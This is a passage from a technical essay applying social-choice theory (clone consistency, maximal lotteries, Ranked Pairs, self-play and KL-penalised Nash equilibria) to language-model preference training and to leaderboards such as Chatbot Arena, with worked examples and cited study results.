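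The strict version of his condition requires that a developer could delete *either* member of the pair without changing the outcome for outsiders, and that the remaining member wins if one of the pair won before. As mentioned earlier, no rule that follows the majority on two candidates can satisfy it for any α above zero. The proof uses 2k + 1 voters:

| k voters | k voters | 1 voter |
|---|---|---|
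| a | c | a |
| b | b | c |
| c | a | b |

Every voter ranks b and c next to each other, and all but one rank a and b next to each other. If a wins, b should win once a is removed, but c beats b by one vote. If b or c wins, the other should win once the winner is removed, but a beats each of them by one vote. Every possible winner therefore violates the condition. As k grows, a and b become arbitrarily close to exact clones.

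Delemazure concedes that this condition may be too strong, because the voters who separate the pair may rank one of them first and the other last. The condition can then require a candidate whom some voters rank last to win once the other is deleted. His weaker version requires only that at least one of the pair can be deleted safely. With three candidates, and ignoring ties for first place, instant-runoff voting satisfies the weaker version as long as α is at most 1/3, and Ranked Pairs and Schulze satisfy it for every α. With four or more candidates, all three rules fail for every α or β above zero.

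One choice of the free parameter in his counterexample for Ranked Pairs and Schulze gives 100 voters, 87 of whom rank a and b together. Both rules elect a. If a withdraws, d wins, and if b withdraws, c wins, so the pair can only win when both are running. On the same rankings, the maximal lottery gives a 0.12, b 0.08 and c 0.80. The cause is again the lopsided contest inside the pair, where a beats b by a margin of 0.80, which raises c's probability. If a withdraws, c's probability falls to at most 1/7 and d gets the rest.

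With three candidates, maximal lotteries do worse than Ranked Pairs. In the housing cycle, a rule with a single winner must choose either renting or buying when both wordings are present, and one of the two wordings can always be deleted without changing that choice. The maximal lottery gives buying a probability of 0.71, and deleting either wording changes this to 0 or 1. Because it randomises, it can therefore fail even the weaker condition for arbitrarily small α. When there is a Condorcet winner, maximal lotteries satisfy the condition, as does any rule that elects that winner, because deleting a member of the pair that isn't the winner leaves the result unchanged.

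### A randomised rule that passes

For randomised rules, Delemazure suggests as future work a weaker requirement, under which deleting an approximate clone may change another candidate's probability only by an amount that depends on α or β. If that amount must vanish as the clones become exact, maximal lotteries fail the requirement, as the housing example shows, and so does every randomised rule that picks the majority's choice with certainty from two candidates. In the proof's three-candidate profile, c is certain to win once a is deleted, so c would need a probability close to 1 before the deletion. But b is an exact clone of c, and a is certain to win once b is deleted, so a would also need a probability of 1.

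Random dictatorship passes easily. When a candidate drops out, only the voters who ranked it first change their vote. Those who ranked its near-clone second switch to the near-clone, so at most a share α of voters can move to an outsider, and no outsider's probability can change by more than α. In the housing example, random dictatorship recommends buying with probability 0.49 when x is the only renting answer, 0.51 when y is, and 0.49 when both are present. The maximal lottery recommends buying with probability 0, 1 and 0.71 in the same three cases.

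This advantage complicates the earlier comparison, in which the maximal lottery was more robust. Random dictatorship's shift of 0.1 in that example was within what α allows. Random dictatorship shifts a little with every imperfect clone, while a maximal lottery is unaffected by most of them but changes drastically near a tie. Which is better depends on how often contests are that close, and on whether a developer minds random dictatorship sometimes giving a minority's favourite answer even when a contest isn't close.

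### How often near-clones change real outcomes

Delemazure also counts approximate clones in three collections of rankings. The most relevant collection comes from deliberation experiments in which a language model wrote four statements meant to express a group's view on a topic such as climate change, and five participants ranked them. Of these 2,581 small elections, 36.5% contain at least one pair of exact clones, compared with 17.3% when he generates rankings at random. One likely reason is that some statements were similar. Another is that many groups nearly agreed on the whole ranking, which makes neighbouring statements clones whether or not they resemble each other.

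Exact clones disappear in larger electorates. They appear in 46% of 48 figure-skating competitions with seven to nine judges each, but in none of 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties often field several candidates and only voters who ranked everyone are counted. In the average Scottish election, 24% of voters separate even the closest pair by ranking another candidate between them. Among pairs that at most 20% of voters separate (α ≤ 0.2), 99.4% belong to the same party. When only candidates from different parties are compared, the average for the closest pair rises to 45%. A shared party label therefore predicts near-clones fairly well, much as one would hope shared meaning does for text.

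He then deletes candidates and checks the strict condition. The figures are the shares of pairs that satisfy it:

| Data and rule | Exact clones | Near-clones (α up to 0.2) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation, instant-runoff | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Deliberation, Ranked Pairs | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Deliberation, Borda | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Deliberation, plurality | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
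| Scotland, instant-runoff | – | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Scotland, Ranked Pairs | – | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Scotland, Borda | – | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Scotland, plurality | – | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Rules that resist exact clones evidently also have some resistance to approximate ones, despite the theorems. Ranked Pairs keeps a lead of 10 to 12 percentage points over Borda's rule on near-clones, but in the deliberation data it fails for about one pair in six. This test is coarse because, with five participants, a near-clone in this table is a pair that exactly one person separates. One person in five can easily reverse a majority. In the skating data, every rule passes for all near-clones because there is usually a clear winner.

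The weaker condition holds for at least 90% of all pairs in every dataset and under every rule, but even pairs that are far from being clones usually satisfy it. Instant-runoff voting violates it for 5% of deliberation pairs with an α of 0.4, and for only 3% of pairs that nobody ranks together. Pairs of the second kind often include an obvious loser, and removing that candidate doesn't violate the condition. Delemazure concludes that the weaker condition may be too weak to mean much in practice.

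Ranked Pairs is probably the best guide to how maximal lotteries would behave here. Both choose the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so they can differ only in elections without one. Such elections may be more common with many sampled responses than with four statements, and in them the lottery's probabilities can shift without any candidate strictly winning or losing.

### Noise turns copies into near-clones

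All of this assumes that the developer knows the margins, but in practice they are estimates, and sampling error can turn even word-for-word copies into near-clones. Suppose annotators are evenly divided between a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, and the candidate set contains k copies of the river and one thief. A separate group of annotators judges each pair, with the same odd number of people in every group, and they choose at random between two copies. Every measured margin is then an independent draw from the same distribution, centred on zero, so the data can't distinguish the thief from any of the rivers. On average, each of the k + 1 candidates gets an equal share of the maximal lottery. The rivers' combined expected share is therefore 1/2 with one copy and 5/6 with five.

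The measured margins of the copies aren't equal, so the result doesn't violate cloning consistency. But an idea still gains probability because the model wrote it more often, which is the outcome cloning consistency was supposed to prevent.

The effect shrinks as more annotators judge each pair. If 55% of annotators prefer the thief and 101 of them judge each pair, the thief beats any one river about 84% of the time, but beats all five only about 43% of the time. With 1,001 annotators per pair, it beats all five more than 99% of the time. Few developers collect close to that many comparisons for one prompt.

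A trained preference model solves the problem for exact copies because it gives identical text identical win rates, but it may not solve it for paraphrases. The reward models in *reWordBench* often reversed a ranking after a rewording, and a preference model with similar errors would give five river metaphors slightly different win rates against the thief metaphor. Each additional river metaphor would then add a chance that one beats the thief metaphor by luck, and this effect is stronger when the errors are more independent.

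## How the policy that generates responses sets the choice set

A model's habits can also influence the choice without noise. Even if the developer knows every margin exactly and all the river metaphors are exact clones, the generating policy still determines which answers people compare, and no voting rule can choose an answer the model never wrote.

### Multiplicity and coverage

Multiplicity is the number of copies of an answer in the candidate set, and coverage is whether the set contains the answer at all. Cloning consistency removes only the dependence on multiplicity. Having five copies of the river answer is equivalent to having one, but omitting the answer entirely can still change the outcome.

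If the policy gives an answer total probability q across all its wordings, then n independent samples contain that answer nq times on average, and at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Policy's probability for the answer | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

If the policy generates an answer 2% of the time, most batches of 16 samples will not include it. The developer would need 149 samples per batch to include it 95% of the time.

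Leaving out an answer doesn't change the maximal lottery if the lottery over all the answers gives it zero probability, because that lottery still satisfies the inequalities that define a maximal lottery over the rest. Maximal lotteries typically concentrate on a few answers, so a developer may need to cover only those, but it's hard to know which ones they are before anyone has compared them.

Extra copies also have a legitimate use, because a model that writes five river metaphors has more chances to write a good one than a model that writes one. If the five are exact clones, the extra samples can improve the wording without raising the total probability that maximal lotteries assign to river metaphors.

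### A cycle with one rare answer

Suppose answer a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all by the same margin. The maximal lottery over the full set gives each answer probability 1/3. The policy generates a with probability 0.60, b with 0.35 and c with 0.05, and repeated answers are exact duplicates. The developer draws eight samples, computes the maximal lottery over them and outputs an answer drawn from that lottery.

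| Answers in the batch | Probability | Result of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.646 | a |
| a, b and c | 0.321 | 1/3 each |
| a only | 0.017 | a |
| a and c | 0.015 | c |
| b, with or without c | 0.001 | b |

The number of copies of a response has no effect in any row. A batch of seven a's and one b gives the same result as one with four of each. But about two thirds of batches don't contain c, and without c, nothing beats a. Averaged over batches, the developer outputs a with probability 0.77, b with 0.11 and c with 0.12.

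Answer b gets slightly less probability than c, although the policy generates it seven times as often. Answer b loses whenever it appears with a but without c, so it can be selected only from the rare batches that contain all three answers or lack a. Answer c is usually absent, but it wins outright in the few batches that contain only a and c.

The averaged distribution isn't a maximal lottery. It loses to c by about 0.13 if the margin in each contest is 0.2, so annotators would prefer c to the developer's output 57% of the time. Larger batches help, but slowly. The averages are 0.63, 0.19 and 0.19 with 16 samples, and 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 with 64.

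### How often models repeat themselves

Real distributions can be more lopsided than this one. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* labelled the images in 750 responses containing metaphors for time, fifty from each of 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4% and a candle in 2.3%. The shares total more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. Sixteen responses drawn from this pool would include at least one candle with probability 0.31.

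A developer who samples a single model may get even less coverage. Much of the variety came from five models that often replied with several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and 26 of the pool's 37 images never appeared.

For a wider range of prompts, *Artificial Hivemind* sampled 50 responses per query from each of 25 models. The average similarity among one model's responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Combining models doesn't obviously solve the problem, since the average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. But in the later critique, 20 to 32% of response pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8.

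Counting distinct answers measures coverage more directly. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, drew ten samples per prompt and treated two responses as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They used a trained classifier to apply this criterion.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten samples |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 |
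| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 |

These models date from 2024, and the figures are approximate because the classifier matched human labels on only 79% of test pairs. Within both the Gemma and Llama families, the smallest model produced the most distinct answers, but small models are not necessarily better generators. On a measure that combined novelty with quality, Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81 out of 10, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

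*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about current models. It scored answers to questions about laboratory protocols and calculated how much a scientist could gain by picking the best of ten attempts. Claude Opus 5 gained 39.5% of the credit it had missed with one attempt, while three GPT-5.6 models gained between 19.6% and 22.5%. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were statistically indistinguishable with one attempt, but Kimi K3 did better with ten. These results concern variation in quality, not the number of distinct answers, but they suggest that two models can be equally good on a single sample and still give a developer quite different candidate sets.

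### Where the narrowing happens

Developers first train a base language model to continue text, then tune it to answer users. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models by asking for stories that began "Once upon a time". The tuned versions had substantially lower semantic entropy, which measures variety in meaning. Larger tuned models generally produced less varied output than smaller ones, although for Llama this depended on the prompting method.

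The narrowing can begin before any preference training, during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example responses. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked for one-word answers in 96 categories and scored them against the answers of 105 models. Most of the shift towards the common answers occurred during supervised fine-tuning. The census matched words exactly, which avoided the uncertainty of similarity scores, but one-word answers may not represent longer ones.

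*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the stage at which models lose most of their output diversity varies between models. It followed two lines of models through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses), then reinforcement learning. The "Think" line lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and the "Instruct" line during preference optimisation. On grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line by concentrating its responses on the most common correct strategy.

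Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. A third line, which skipped the first two stages, kept at least 71% of the base model's diversity, with a median of 94%. For Nash learning, the early losses matter most because the reference policy has typically already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so some answers may have become rare before the first preference comparison.

### Scoring against the current policy

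Self-play doesn't use a fixed candidate set. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduced SPO, the algorithm that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used in the colour experiments. For each prompt, SPO samples several responses from the current policy and rewards each one by the proportion of the others it beats. If π is the current policy, the expected reward of a response y is

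P(y over π) = Σ_z π(z) × P(y over z).

This is a Borda score with opponents drawn from the current policy, so duplicates affect every training step. Suppose the winner of each contest in the cycle has a win rate of 0.6. The reward for c is 0.54 in a batch of five a's, two b's and one c, but 0.46 in a batch of two a's, five b's and one c, because c beats a and loses to b.

The unregularised equilibrium is still the maximal lottery, because the weights change as the policy changes. When a response scores above one half, training gives it more probability, so the other responses face it more often. At a maximal lottery, every response with positive probability scores exactly one half and no response scores higher, so training has no better response to shift probability towards. Splitting an answer's probability among exact copies doesn't change any score, because the copies together contribute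 what the original did.

Self-play depends on duplicates because their frequency in a batch reflects how common each opponent is in the current policy, and the algorithm can't find the equilibrium without that information. If a developer removed repeated answers from each batch before calculating rewards, the rewards for the three metaphors for time would be ordinary Borda scores, as long as every batch contained all three images. Each update would then shift probability towards the river, which has the highest Borda score but the lowest probability in the maximal lottery.

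Small batches also do less harm here than in the earlier example. A win rate against the policy is an average over opponents, so averaging it over many small batches gives the correct value. A maximal lottery isn't an average of this kind, which is why averaging the lotteries of small batches put probability 0.77 on response a instead of 1/3. Under self-play, the same batches of eight can move the policy towards equal probabilities, as long as c keeps appearing in some of them.

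The algorithm determines whether the latest policy converges. When preferences form a cycle, simple update rules can make successive policies circle the equilibrium while only their average approaches it. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) cites newer methods that guarantee the latest policy converges.

Coverage remains a problem in a related algorithm called SPPO. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), SPPO samples K responses from the current policy, estimates their win rates against each other and uses these to set a target for the next policy. The target multiplies a response's probability by roughly exp(η × (P(y over π) − 1/2)), where η controls the size of the step. This can raise a tiny probability but not a probability of zero, and the algorithm must sample a response before it can estimate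 its win rate.

Sampling different answers to compare gets harder as training succeeds. Once the policy gives one answer probability 0.99, about 92% of batches of eight contain only that answer, so every comparison in them is a tie. The colour experiments avoided this by drawing uniformly from all the alternatives, but a developer can't do that for an open-ended prompt without a list of the possible answers.

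### The effect of a KL penalty

The usual penalty for departing from the reference policy, μ, is t × KL(π‖μ), where t is its strength and

KL(π‖μ) = Σ_y π(y) × log(π(y)/μ(y)).

Each player in the game then maximises their policy's win rate minus their own penalty. We can find the equilibrium by holding the opponent's policy π′ fixed and differentiating a player's objective with respect to π(y). The result is

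P(y over π′) − t × [log(π(y)/μ(y)) + 1].

At the optimum this must be equal for all responses, since otherwise the player could gain by moving probability from one to another. Solving for π(y), and using the fact that both players have the same policy at the symmetric equilibrium, gives

π(y) ∝ μ(y) × exp(P(y over π)/t).

The formula looks like the one for reward-based training, with the win rate in place of the reward. The difference is that the win rate depends on π itself, so the equation usually needs a numerical solution. For the equal-margin cycle with win rates of 0.6 and the generating policy as the reference, the solutions are:

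| Penalty strength t | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| No penalty | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Weakening the penalty doesn't move every probability steadily towards the maximal lottery. At a penalty strength of 0.1, a is more common than in the reference policy because it beats b, and c, which beats a, is still too rare to offset that advantage.

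Now suppose the reference policy generates c in five exactly tied wordings, each with probability 0.01. All five have the same win rate against the policy, so the exponential factor is the same for each. Their equilibrium probabilities add up to what a single wording with reference probability 0.05 would get, and a and b are unaffected. The unregularised game doesn't determine how the wordings divide this total, but with the penalty they divide it in proportion to their reference probabilities, so each gets a fifth.

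By contrast, increasing the reference probability of an answer as a whole raises its equilibrium share. If c's reference probability rises from 0.05 to 0.10, and those of a and b shrink in proportion, c's equilibrium share at t = 0.1 rises from 0.09 to 0.16. To show that this holds in general, take two reference policies, μ₁ and μ₂, where μ₂ multiplies the odds of one response y* by some λ > 1 and leaves the ratios among the others unchanged. Let π₁ and π₂ be the corresponding equilibria, and D(y) = π₂(y) − π₁(y).

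Taking logarithms of the equilibrium formula for both policies, subtracting, multiplying by D(y) and summing over all responses gives

Σ_y D(y) × [log π₂(y) − log π₁(y)] = D(y*) × log λ.

The normalising constants drop out because the differences D(y) sum to zero. The win rates drop out too. They contribute the sum of D(y) × D(z) × P(y over z) over all pairs, divided by t. Since P(y over z) and P(z over y) add up to one, that sum is half the square of ΣD(y), which is zero. On the left, the two factors in each term have the same sign, so the sum is positive unless the equilibria are identical, which is impossible because the same policy can't satisfy the formula for both references. Therefore D(y*) is positive, and the response with more reference probability gets a larger share.

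A penalised Nash policy depends on how often the reference model gives an answer, but not on how many tied wordings that answer has. If the fine-tuning examples contained many river metaphors, those metaphors keep some advantage even if annotators don't care how common they are.

Under a KL penalty, exact cloning consistency is guaranteed only for clones that tie with each other. Suppose x and y tie and each has reference probability 1/2, but y comes in two wordings with probability 1/4 each. If 60% of annotators prefer the first wording and t is 0.1, y's total probability in the equilibrium falls from 0.50 to 0.493. If everyone prefers the first wording and the penalty is very weak, y's total approaches 1/3. The second wording then gets almost no probability, and the first gets about half as much as x because its reference probability is half as large.

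### Choosing the candidates deliberately

Developers often generate more responses than they use. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (Amin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies which ones to keep for supervised fine-tuning. Keeping a random subset preserves the model's distribution on average, but a small subset may contain several versions of the same answer. Keeping the responses with the highest rewards can reduce variety further, because if one kind of answer dominates the very highest rewards, generating more responses eventually fills the whole subset with that kind. In an experiment on instruction data, keeping the highest-reward responses gave the highest reward but the lowest diversity. A method that balanced quality against similarity covered held-out reference responses best.

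Their goal was to reproduce a distribution of good responses, which a random subset suits well. A developer who plans to compute a maximal lottery doesn't need the subset to reflect the policy's frequencies, and would do better to include as many different answers as possible, with perhaps a few wordings of each. Filtering by reward before computing the lottery is risky because the filter may remove every version of an answer, and the lottery's immunity to clones can't bring that answer back.

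Changing the prompt is an easy way to vary the samples, but it may affect multiplicity more than coverage. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* tested five rewordings of its request for a metaphor on 15 models. Asking the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective number of dimensions of the embedded responses from 44 to 120. Among responses that a labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 0.48 to about 0.35 under the strongest rewordings.

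The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The labelling model failed to classify 39 to 45% of these responses, compared with 20% originally, so some new ideas may have gone uncounted. On this evidence, rewording reduces the dominance of the river metaphor more reliably than it adds new metaphors.

A developer can also show the model its earlier answers and ask for a different one. Zhang and colleagues found that this can produce more varied responses. The samples are then no longer independent, so the formula for coverage doesn't apply. In the cycle, a model that could generate c and followed the instruction would produce all three answers in three attempts, and the lottery would give each a probability of 1/3. The developer could also add an answer written by a person to the candidate set, but self-play would still drop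 it if the policy almost never generated it.

### Several samples from an equilibrium policy

Even with good coverage during training, the trained policy may produce little variety. A maximal lottery can randomise, but when there is a Condorcet winner it always picks that response. Suppose 51% of users prefer x to y and the rest prefer y. The policy always writes x, so an interface that offers users eight samples to choose from would show x eight times.

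Cai and Zheng analyse this problem by having a policy generate k responses, from which the user picks a favourite. They ask how often users like that favourite at least as much as a single response from any rival policy. With one sample, the Nash policy guarantees 1/2, and no policy can guarantee more in general. For any small ε, however, Cai and Zheng construct a population in which the Nash policy's guarantee stays at or below 1/2 + ε however many samples the user sees. In the example with x and y, 49% of users prefer the response of a rival that always writes y to any number of copies of x.

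Cai and Zheng propose a game with k + 1 players instead of two. Each player submits one response, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers their response to all k others. At a symmetric equilibrium, all players use the same policy, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1), and no player can do better by switching to another response. Therefore, given k samples from the equilibrium policy and any rival response, a random user likes at least one of the samples as much as the rival, or more, with probability at least k/(k + 1). Cai and Zheng prove that no method can guarantee a higher probability in general.

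With two samples, the equilibrium policy in the example generates x with probability 0.505 and y with probability 0.495. Against any single rival response, a user then finds at least one of the two samples at least as good 87.5% of the time, compared with 51% under the Nash policy. The improvement comes entirely from showing the minority's answer about as often as the majority's.

This variety is a disadvantage if the user sees only one response. With one sample, a policy that meets the k-sample guarantee is only sure to satisfy users at least 1/(k + 1) of the time, which is 1/9 for a policy designed for eight samples, though the policy in the example does much better. Training is also less well understood, because there is no general proof that self-play with more than two players converges to an equilibrium.

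The larger game also does not preserve cloning consistency. Suppose users split evenly between x and y, and a policy designed for two samples gives each response probability 0.50. Now let y have two wordings that are exact clones, where half of each group of users prefers one wording and half prefers the other. At the equilibrium that gives both wordings equal probability, y's total rises to 0.61. Adding the second wording raises y's total because a user who likes y may be better off seeing both versions. This is reasonable if users care about the difference between them. If the difference is trivial, x loses probability for much the same reason as in ordinary vote splitting, except that cloning helps y instead of hurting it.

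A KL penalty can also preserve some variety. If the reference policy writes x and y equally often and t is 0.1, a 51% majority for x shifts the penalised Nash policy only to 0.525 for x and 0.475 for y. Eight samples then contain both answers more than 99% of the time. But this variety comes from the reference policy, so if y were rare there, it would remain rare after training.

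## Tests in which the candidates are whole models

A developer who compares whole models doesn't face this coverage problem, because the list of alternatives is known in advance. Models also receive far more comparisons than single responses, since a vote on any of a model's answers counts as a vote on the model. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* analysed 33,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes covered 20 models, which form 190 pairs, so the average pair had about 170 votes. Developers often release several versions of one model, so such data also contain natural near-clones.

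### Adding agents to a ranking

The paper treats each task as a voter that ranks agents by their scores. Its Atari data cover eight agents on 54 games. Most of the agents are variants of DQN, but no two games produced the same ranking, so being derived from the same agent evidently doesn't make agents clones.

In one example, adding exact copies of one agent changes the predicted win rate between two others. Agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo, the chess rating system, gives each agent one number and predicts win rates from the differences, much as the Bradley–Terry model does. The best-fitting ratings predict that A beats C about 78% of the time when there is one copy of each agent, but 63% when there are ten copies of B.

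The copies distort the prediction but don't change the winner. Against every opponent, A has a higher win rate than B, and B has a higher win rate than C, so Elo and Borda's rule rank them A, B, C no matter how many copies of each there are. The maximal lottery always gives A probability 1.

The researchers used the Atari data to test the effect of adding new agents instead of copies. They added a human player's scores and those of a program that acts at random. Elo and Borda's rule kept the original eight agents in the same order. Plurality, which counts first places, put the human above Rainbow, the previous winner.

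To get a full ranking from maximal lotteries, the researchers computed a lottery, removed every agent with positive probability and repeated the process on the rest. When they added the human and the random program, A3C and a "duelling" variant of DQN swapped places, and A3C's probability in its round fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The two agents tie with each other, so their order depends on which maximal lottery the software happens to return. Both beat the human and the random program, so adding those candidates didn't cause the swap.

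Near-ties matter in the Chatbot Arena votes too. In one round, GPT4All-13B-Snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by two votes, RWKV beat ChatGLM-6B by 20, and ChatGLM beat GPT4All by two. The three-cycle formula gives GPT4All probability 0.83 and the other two 0.08 each, as the paper reports. If two of the users who preferred ChatGLM to GPT4All had voted the other way, GPT4All would have beaten every remaining model and received probability 1.

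These margins are vote counts, so they can differ between clones. Suppose two identical models each win 60% of their comparisons with the same rival, one over 200 votes and the other over 50. Their margins are 40 votes and 10 votes, so a maximal lottery wouldn't treat them as clones. Dividing each margin by the number of votes on that pair fixes this.

### Nash averaging and its successors

Researchers who rate game-playing agents encountered the problem of copies earlier. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) explains that a player who always chooses rock gets a higher Elo rating if more scissors players enter the tournament. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging as a solution. In one version, two players each choose an agent, and in another, one chooses an agent and the other a task. An agent's rating is its expected score against the equilibrium strategy.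 Copies create many equilibria, so the method selects the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible.

The paper describes the method as invariant to redundant agents and tasks, but this can fail when different agents tie exactly. Suppose a and b tie, c loses to a by 0.2 and to b by 0.6, and d loses to a by 0.6 and to b by 0.3. The maximum-entropy equilibrium gives a and b half each, so c's rating is −0.40 and d's is −0.45. If a second copy of b is added, a and the two copies of b get a third each. The ratings become −0.47 for c and −0.40 for d, which reverses their order. This flaw is minor because such ties are rare when win rates come from many games.

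Invariance to copies of *tasks* has a more serious drawback. The player who chooses tasks tries to minimize the agents' scores, and ignores most of the tasks. On the Atari data, Nash averaging used four of the 54 games and rated four agents as equal best. With the human and the random program added, it again used four games, but only one of the first four. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, it used two tasks and tied GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-turbo, although GPT-4 came first on seven of the eight.

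Maximal lotteries avoid this because they treat tasks as voters and count every vote. A duplicated task therefore counts twice, which lets an evaluator give important tasks more weight. But cloning consistency does not protect against near-duplicate *prompts*. If a third of a site's users ask for help with the same kind of code, their requests supply a third of the votes that determine the margin.

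*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended clone-invariant ratings to games with any number of players, whose interests need not be directly opposed, and tried the method on language models, among other domains. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random device recommends a choice to each player, and no player would do better by committing beforehand to a fixed choice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still cites invariance to clones as a reason to use equilibrium-based ratings.

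### Robust lotteries

Evaluators also have to decide whose votes to pool. Khalaf and colleagues studied this with three collections of votes, including 37,109 from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Those votes compared 23 models on prompts in four languages between April and July 2025. The maximal lottery for the pooled votes gave Gemini 2.5 Pro probability 1, but the lotteries for separate languages were very different. The last two columns give a lottery's win rate against its toughest opponent among voters in that language.

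| Language | Votes per pair of models | Maximal lottery for that language | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Robust lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 103 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.75, o4 Mini 0.20, DeepSeek R1 0.05 | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 19 | o3 1.00 | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 14 | Seven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.03 | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 10 | Five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.45 | 33.3% | 43.9% |

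A robust lottery aims to do well for every plausible mix of groups. Let M_k be the margin matrix for group k and w_k that group's share of the population. The evaluator starts with a reference mix and chooses a radius ρ, the largest share of the population that can move from some groups to others. The robust lottery is the p that maximises

min over w, min over y, of Σ_k w_k Σ_x p(x) M_k(x,y),

where w ranges over all mixes within the radius and y over all models. If ρ is 0, this is the ordinary maximal lottery. If ρ is 1, any mix is possible, so the lottery protects the group it serves worst. Linear programming can solve this problem as well.

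On LMArena with ρ = 1, the robust lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 0.36, DeepSeek R1 0.30, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 0.27 and Claude Opus 4 0.07. Its guaranteed win rate was 15 percentage points higher than that of Gemini alone in Russian and 11 higher in Chinese, but 3 to 4 lower in English and Polish. At the prices Khalaf and colleagues list, the lottery raises the average cost of a million input tokens from $1.25 to about $1.60, mostly because Opus 4 is expensive. The rule also loses population consistency, which means that a lottery that is robust for each of two sets of possible margins may not be robust for their mixture.

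Some of the apparent disagreement between languages is probably noise. If a model were even with all 22 rivals and faced each one in 14 votes, its worst measured win rate would average about 28% after the smoothing that Khalaf and colleagues apply. Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst win rate in Russian is close to that. Tests on held-out votes give better evidence that robust lotteries help. As ρ increased, the win rate for the worst-served group rose, and the gap between win rates on training and held-out votes shrank from roughly 6 percentage points to 2.

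The 23 models include several that are closely related, such as Opus 4 with and without extended "thinking". The theorem mentioned earlier shows that adding inferior versions can't change the robust lottery's probabilities for other models, but real versions aren't always inferior against every opponent. In the Russian votes, both versions of Opus 4 have positive probability, which would be impossible if one did strictly worse against every opponent. The robust lottery gives the experimental Maverick more than a quarter of the probability and the other version none, so two models with nearly the same name can be far from clones.

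The experiments didn't add or remove versions to see how the other models' probabilities changed. Such a test would be easy to run on the same votes, but it couldn't show whether two versions are nearly exact clones. With all four languages pooled, each pair of models has about 147 votes, so the difference between two versions' win rates against the same rival has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Smaller differences can change a maximal lottery when contests are close.

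### Submitting many variants to a leaderboard

Companies have a reason to submit near-identical models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena had let a few providers test many variants privately and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which also submits models to the site, as the paper acknowledges.

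Even if the 27 variants had been identical, choosing the best score would have raised the reported rating. With 3,000 votes each, random error in an Elo-style rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points. The best of 27 such ratings is on average about two standard deviations too high, or 13 points. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the top-ranked model on the site had a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place, which corresponds to a gap of 56 points. So luck alone could raise a rating by nearly a quarter of that gap.

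Hays and colleagues call this gain from an extra random draw the "lottery ticket" effect. They distinguish it from the "new competitor" effect, in which a clone changes the fitted ratings by adding comparisons with every existing model. This second effect can help or hurt the producer. They prove that if votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the new-competitor effect shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of votes per pair. In simulations calibrated to the site's data, one or a few clones could substantially improve some models' ranks.

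When voters disagree in ways the Bradley–Terry model can't represent, the new-competitor effect can persist no matter how many votes are collected, as when copies of c put b above a. Cloning consistency prevents this, but a producer can still benefit from luck.

| Source of the producer's gain | Does it vanish with unlimited votes? | Does cloning consistency prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several noisy scores for identical models | Yes | No |
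| Clones as extra opponents, when voters disagree | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Extra votes and prompts to train on | No | No |

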